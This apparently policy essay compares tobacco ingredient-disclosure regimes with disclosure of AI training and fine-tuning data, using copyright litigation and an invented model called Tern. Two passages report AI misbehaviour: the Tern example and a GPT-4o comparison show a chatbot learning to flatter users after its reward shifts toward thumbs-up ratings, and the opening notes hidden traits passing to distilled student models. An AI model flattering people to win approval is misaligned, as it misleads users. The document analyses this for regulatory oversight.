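Testing the student model is a safeguard only if the tester knows what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect on seven further tasks and describes the main threat as a trait that nobody specified or tested for. Tobacco laboratories have an easier job because they can test for a list of known poisons.

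### Legal exposure

Tobacco companies have lost or settled enormous lawsuits over the harm of smoking and their lies about it, but listing cocoa as an ingredient gave nobody a reason to sue. The secret that could hurt a company was why it used an additive, for instance to help nicotine reach the smoker.

A book in a training set can be grounds for a lawsuit by itself. American law lets courts award up to $150,000 for each registered work wilfully copied without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without consent, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The fines for failing to publish a summary of training data are much smaller for all but the largest companies, so a developer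 whose data could get it sued has little financial reason to disclose it.

A developer with nothing to hide also has reason to be cautious. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case for Meta, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. The two judges thus disagreed about whether a company may train without permission on books it obtained lawfully.

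Matulionyte links the decline in disclosure to such suits and counts more than forty in the United States. Stability AI named the public image collection used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion, then said less about its data with each new version. Matulionyte doubts that trade-secret law protects this secrecy, because hiding a dataset that anyone can download gives a company no competitive advantage, though it may help the company avoid lawsuits.

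Her argument is persuasive for public collections but weaker for carefully selected ones, which she accepts may be valuable secrets. It also addresses only the objection that disclosure would destroy property, and a developer who loses the trade-secret argument can still prefer to break the disclosure rule.

The AI Act's summary of training data is meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so exposing developers to lawsuits is arguably its purpose. But companies that must report their own liability are likely to write vague reports. Confidential filing would reduce the risk of lawsuits but not remove it, because a court might still order a developer to hand over its copy. Copyright is a smaller obstacle to reporting on fine-tuning, so the tobacco comparison fits better there than for web data.

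### What lawsuits have brought out

Lawsuits have also forced disclosures that no reporting law achieved. Minnesota's settlement with the tobacco companies in May 1998 opened their internal documents to the public in a depository. A settlement with 46 states that November required the companies to put documents on websites. The University of California, San Francisco, now keeps more than 14 million industry documents in a searchable online library.

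Those files contained the companies' reasons, which the ingredient lists had left out. The independent review that found menthol makes inhaling easier for new smokers relied on the files, and so did the 2006 court ruling on light cigarettes.

The copyright cases have produced smaller disclosures, but faster. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic downloaded a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books in early 2021, at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis later that year, and at least two million from another site in 2022. It later spent millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books. In the Meta case, unsealed emails showed employees discussing the legal risk of using Library Genesis, and one proposed that the company not disclose it. The public learned this within about four years of the first downloads, while smokers waited decades for comparable disclosures.

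The cases also gave some authors a way to search for their books, which no disclosure law requires. In March 2025 The Atlantic published a tool for searching Library Genesis, and authors could look up their books in the list of works covered by the Anthropic settlement. But a match shows only that a book was in the pirated library, not that a particular model trained on it.

In their settlements, the tobacco companies had to publish their files, while Anthropic had to destroy its pirated copies. Destroying them suited authors who wanted the copying to end, but it left researchers with less to study. The plaintiffs in Minnesota were a state and a health insurer with an interest in exposing an industry, whereas authors mostly want payment and control over their work. Authors have no reason to ask how a developer instructed its raters or what it rewarded. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute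 for reporting on fine-tuning, because it leaves few injured owners to sue.

### The three gaps

Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness of AI data rules to three gaps, and the tobacco record supports some of them better than others. One, the specification gap, is the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and the information it requires. For example, showing that data represent the public takes a large random sample or the entire dataset, but neither California nor the EU requires developers of general-purpose models to provide either. Buyers who want to avoid products built on badly paid labelling need to know what the workers earned, and they could not verify the figure if they were given it.

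The pooled American lists could not show which additives were dangerous. The section 904 reports and the European portal contain the missing detail, but the 30,000 pages of European additive studies show that asking for more information is not enough.

Enforcement can fail to make companies file or to ensure that their reports are true. The tobacco experience gives grounds for optimism about filing. CDC's certificates gave cigarette companies a strong reason to file, and the threat of fines seems to have had a similar effect on the leading AI developers.

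Tobacco disclosures have a poor record of accuracy, as the unflagged additives in the European portal show. FDA and the European laboratories can at least test cigarettes for particular substances. An AI regulator that relied on written summaries would have less evidence, so the accuracy gap is probably wider for AI than for tobacco.

Tobacco gives the strongest support for the impact gap, the gap between disclosure and any change in conduct. Shen and colleagues argue that even when buyers understand a disclosure and have alternatives, it works only if their pressure pushes companies in the direction the law intended. Makers of additive-free cigarettes responded to smokers' worries without making a safer product, and nicotine yields rose under annual reporting.

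Disclosure rules can also have the unwanted effect of making companies over-report. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products declared it, because a company risks less by over-reporting than by leaving it out. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material carries similarly little risk, since Google could safely say it about any dataset.

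The impact gap is not inevitable, though. Reported sales triggered the EU's flavour ban on heated tobacco, and researchers used the Massachusetts nicotine filings to produce evidence that reached Congress. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits rather than for ordinary consumers. The AI Accountability Lab, which has graded the EU summaries, is an early example of such an intermediary.

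## A tobacco-style reporting scheme applied to one AI model

Suppose a company called Ashdown releases a chatbot model called Tern. Both are invented, and so are all the figures about them. Ashdown pre-trained Tern on 10 trillion tokens:

| Input | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from its own crawl | 7.2 trillion | 72% |
| Computer code | 1.4 trillion | 14% |
| Text written by Plover, an older Ashdown model that it never released | 1 trillion | 10% |
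| Users' conversations with an earlier chatbot | 300 billion | 3% |
| Licensed books | 100 billion | 1% |

The crawl picked up 25 billion tokens from a site that hosts about 200,000 pirated novels, and 5 billion tokens of virology papers.

Ashdown then fine-tuned Tern in two stages. First it trained Tern on 200,000 sample requests with good answers, which contractors had written. In the second stage, raters following a 40-page guide compared a million pairs of Tern's answers, and Ashdown trained a second model to predict their choices. It then trained Tern on a reward that was 80% the second model's predictions and 20% thumbs-up ratings from users. The two stages used 2.2 billion tokens, about 0.02% as many as pre-training.

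Six months later, Ashdown changes the reward split to 60% and 40% without adding any new kind of data. Tern begins to flatter people, much as GPT-4o did after OpenAI started rewarding thumbs-up ratings. A good reporting scheme should capture this.

The staff numbers below are rough guesses for an agency that supervises 126 models, the number on the AI Accountability Lab's list in early December.

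### A pooled list

Under rules like those the United States adopted in 1984, Ashdown would give the names of its inputs to a law firm. The firm would combine them with every other developer's and send the agency a single list, without amounts or company names. Ashdown's entries would be about six million web domains, a code archive, forty book publishers, "user conversations", "Plover", "contractors' answers", "rater comparisons" and "user ratings".

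Rivals would learn that certain publishers sell to AI companies, but not which companies buy. An official could see that at least one developer had crawled the pirate site, but not which one. Nobody could check the list against any product, and it would stay the same when Ashdown changed Tern's reward. One clerk could run the scheme, and developers would be unlikely to sue.

Publishing the list would make it slightly more useful, because authors' groups would know which pirate sites the industry had used and could press each company about them.

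### A ranked list and a list of every work

Massachusetts wanted the ingredients of each brand listed in descending order by weight. Ashdown's list for Tern would be web pages, code, text written by Plover, user conversations, licensed books, rater comparisons, and contractors' answers. A rival would learn that Ashdown had used far more model-written text than books, which is a real hint but far from a recipe.

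The order depends on how finely Ashdown has to divide its data. If it must list each website separately, even a site that supplied 1% of the crawl would account for only 72 billion tokens, fewer than the licensed books. The list would then begin with code, and a reader could easily miss that most of the data came from the web. In the short version, fine-tuning comes last, which could mislead readers into thinking it matters least.

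Copyright holders want a much longer list. The European Parliament's March resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content", including content used in fine-tuning. In the United States, the CLEAR Act, a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, would require companies to file a summary of all the copyrighted works used, which the Copyright Office would post in a public database. Senator Schiff's office (2026) says companies would face civil penalties for not filing. Another American bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce a published "Training Data Use Record", according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026).

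Ashdown could list its licensed books, perhaps 800,000 titles, from its contracts. At a thousand tokens a page, its crawl comes to about seven billion pages, and copyright protects most of them without registration. The legal site SCL doubted in *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI* that the Parliament's list was realistic. That doubt is justified if the list must name works and authors. A list of web addresses is easier, because crawlers often keep the address and date of each page, as *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) points out. Digitised books and recordings often lack even those records.

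Seven billion addresses are too many to read, but people could search them. Have I Been Trained, a site described in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025), lets artists search the LAION image collections by picture, name or web address. They can also ask for removal from future versions, but this doesn't affect models that developers have already trained.

With such a tool, a novelist could type in a sentence from her book and find it on the pirate site. A match would not always prove that the book was copied without permission, because the sentence might come from a review that quoted it, and Matulionyte notes that the data rarely record who owns a work or whether anyone licensed it. A search that finds nothing is harder to trust, because only someone with the original data can confirm that the index is complete. Ashdown would also have to limit the number of searches, or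 a rival could send millions to map its sources.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports a fear that transparency rules will mainly help major rights holders and leave individual creators out. This is a good argument against a bare list, which a large publisher can pay someone to search, but a weaker one against a free search tool.

Ashdown could cite the Massachusetts ruling to oppose publishing any list. The European Parliament argues that merely identifying third-party content reveals no trade secret under EU law. That argument is convincing for public web pages but less so for the names of forty publishers, because a rival could approach them. Two people could check that 126 lists had arrived, and perhaps five more could test the search tools.

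Fine-tuning data are easier to itemise. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* expects them to be smaller, more specialised and less often available online. But Ashdown could publish all 200,000 contractors' answers and every comparison without disclosing how it weighted the reward.

### A confidential filing with secrets marked

If Ashdown had to report as cigarette makers do in Europe, it would give the agency everything: the shares, the publishers, Plover's own training, the raters' guide, the reward formula and a sample of the comparisons. It would also mark what it considered secret, probably the publishers, Plover, the guide and the formula. Unless an official disputed the markings, the public would see little more than "web pages, code, books, user conversations, synthetic data and human feedback".

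But the agency would see the reward change from 80/20 to 60/40 if the form had a field for it and Ashdown had to report changes promptly. The agency could then ask for tests of flattery. The EU's confidential form has no such field.

This scheme is expensive to run. If an analyst needs two weeks for each file, 126 files take about six people a year. The agency needs about seven more to inspect the actual data and training records of ten models a year, if four people spend two months on each. With two lawyers to contest secrecy claims, it needs about 15 staff. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a central portal for the EU's public summaries, with more structured fields and a link from each modified model to the original's summary. The same design would save time on confidential files.

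Britain has debated a similar scheme. On 6 March 2026 a House of Lords committee called for a law requiring detailed disclosure, including confidential reports to a regulator, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Another firm, Wiggin, reports that the government chose to develop best practice with industry first, which might inform later legislation. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* reports that AI companies had asked for high-level, industry-led disclosure. Since the largest developers published less about their data in the years when disclosure was voluntary, best practice is unlikely to get the raters' guide disclosed.

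The European Parliament would have the EU's intellectual property office, or a similar body, tell rights holders when a developer had used their work, so the novelist could learn about the pirate site without Ashdown publishing anything. If a developer had not met its disclosure duties, courts would presume that it had used the work, and a developer that lost such a case would pay the other side's legal costs.

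That presumption addresses the main weakness of copyright disclosure, which is that developers are usually better off not disclosing. Under it, Ashdown would gain little by hiding the pirate site. The European Commission did not commit to the presumption in its reply. The presumption would achieve little for fine-tuning, because no outside author owns the reward formula or could sue over it.

An independent audit is another option. Matulionyte examines a proposal by Han, another legal writer, under which a certifying body would inspect the data in confidence and confirm that the developer had cleared the rights. Auditors could do this for Tern's licensed books, which are 1% of its data, by reading the contracts, but they could not do it for its seven billion web pages. Matulionyte points out that ownership records are missing or wrong, that the legal answer depends on which country's law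 applies, and that only courts can finally decide whether a copyright exception covers the copying.

She would instead let developers choose a suitable measure for each dataset from an industry code, and would limit the damages they owe if they also make reasonable efforts to clear rights. Ashdown might certify its book data, offer a search tool for its web crawl and summarise its user conversations. This approach suits a mixed dataset like Tern's better than any single rule does. However, developers may choose whichever measure reveals least, so a regulator would need the power to reject their choice.

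A confidential filing is the hardest detailed format to challenge in court. Texas collected ranked ingredient lists on similar terms, and the cigarette companies never sued. Ashdown would mainly worry that authors might get a court order for its copy of the filing.

### A public list of hazards

Minnesota asked cigarette companies about only five substances and published the answers. An AI agency could likewise require reports on a few inputs: known images of child abuse, pirated libraries, research on making pathogens more dangerous, malicious code, and text from any model with a known safety fault. Ashdown would report that its training data included no known abuse images, 25 billion tokens from the pirate site, some malicious code, and an uncertain amount of the pathogen research. It would not report text from Plover, because it has not noticed anything wrong with that model.

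Rivals would gain nothing from these answers, but the agency could press Ashdown to filter the virology papers out of its next model, and authors could sue over the novels. The threat of lawsuits would tempt Ashdown to write that its data "may include" pirated material, so the form should require amounts.

The agency could partly check the virology answer by questioning the model, without seeing any data. The agency would need perhaps ten scientists to maintain the list and run tests, and they would have to work faster than FDA, which took almost seven years to add 18 chemicals to its own list. In an American court, Ashdown's strongest challenge would be to the entries that call for judgement. Whether a paper is dangerous is open to argument, unlike whether a file matches a known illegal image, and the company could say that the state was forcing it to criticise its own product.

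For fine-tuning, the list would have to include practices as well as data. One entry might give the share of the reward that depends on users' approval, in bands of none, up to a quarter, and more than a quarter. When Ashdown changed Tern, Tern's entry would have moved up a band, and anyone could have seen the change. The bands would reveal little of the formula. But some people would probably assume that a chatbot in the lowest band was safe, as some smokers assumed additive-free cigarettes were.

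### Compulsory studies

The EU made cigarette companies study 15 priority additives. Suppose the agency names two priority inputs, model-written text and user ratings.

To measure the effect of Plover's text, Ashdown would have to train a second Tern without it, at roughly the cost of the first. It would more likely compare small models, and anyone who disliked the result could object that it doesn't apply to large ones. The effect of user ratings is much easier to study. Ashdown already has the pre-trained model and the comparisons, so it can repeat the second stage with user ratings at 0%, 20% and 40% of the reward and test each version for flattery. These tests would have exposed the problem before Ashdown released the change.

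In the tobacco studies, the companies designed their own tests and set statistical thresholds that small effects could not meet. To avoid this, the agency would have to fix the method and the measure of flattery in advance, and do its own questioning of the test versions. With outside reviewers, that might take 15 people. For copyright, too, *Governing Copyright Responsibly* found no instrument that requires measuring how much a work influences a model's output.

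Rivals would learn more from the published studies than from any of the lists, because the studies are research that Ashdown paid for. The law could require rivals that relied on them to pay Ashdown, as American pesticide law does, or let developers that use the same input share one study. Ashdown's legal complaints would most likely be about the cost of the studies and exactly what the law requires it to study.

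### A ban on one input

Finally, suppose the agency bans pirated books. Ashdown removes the pirate site from its next crawl, but some of the novels remain on other sites. Plover had also trained on the novels, so its trillion tokens of text may contain close retellings. That text would then replace the banned books much as synthetic coolants replaced menthol in California.

An inspector with access to the data could search for exact copies of a work, and could also find altered copies by using fingerprints that still match after small changes. The European Commission is finishing a study of a registry where owners could record such fingerprints for works they do not want developers to use. Each entry would amount to a ban on using that work. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* found little evidence that developers systematically match images against copyright databases. They probably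 don't because of the cost, gaps in the databases and doubts about the law.

A ban discloses nothing to rivals, so the trade-secret objection would not apply. Ashdown would instead question whether the agency had the power to impose it, as Brazil's cigarette makers did. A registry would have a stronger legal basis in Europe, where rights holders can already opt out of commercial data mining. Five inspectors might be enough.

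A ban on rewarding user ratings would be easy to evade. Ashdown could tell its raters to prefer whatever answers users tend to like, and Tern would flatter people just as much. Inspectors would notice only if they had the raters' guide. The agency might do better to limit flattery itself, measured by a standard test, as the reviewers of the European additive studies wanted limits on toxicants in smoke.

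### The formats compared

| Format | What a rival learns | What a regulator can do | Who can check it | Staff | Main legal objection | Would it catch Tern's new reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled list | Almost nothing | See which inputs the industry uses | Nobody | 1 | Hardly any | No |
| Ranked public list | Main inputs and their order | Question a named developer | Agency, with access to the data | 2, or 7 with search tools | Publication takes trade secrets | No |
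| Confidential filing, secrets marked | Whatever the developer leaves unmarked | Follow each model's recipe over time | Agency inspectors or auditors | 15 | Weak; developers fear court orders to hand it over | Yes, if the form asks |
| Public list of hazards | Very little | Press for filtering; warn the public | Agency, partly by testing the model | 10 | Compelled speech, where a hazard is open to argument | Yes, if it covers practices |
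| Compulsory studies | Research results | Learn an input's effect and set limits | Agency and outside reviewers | 15 | Cost and scope of the duty | Yes, before release |
| Ban on one input | Nothing | Order removal | Inspectors, for exact or near copies | 5 | Agency lacks the power | Only if it covers the reward, and then easy to evade |
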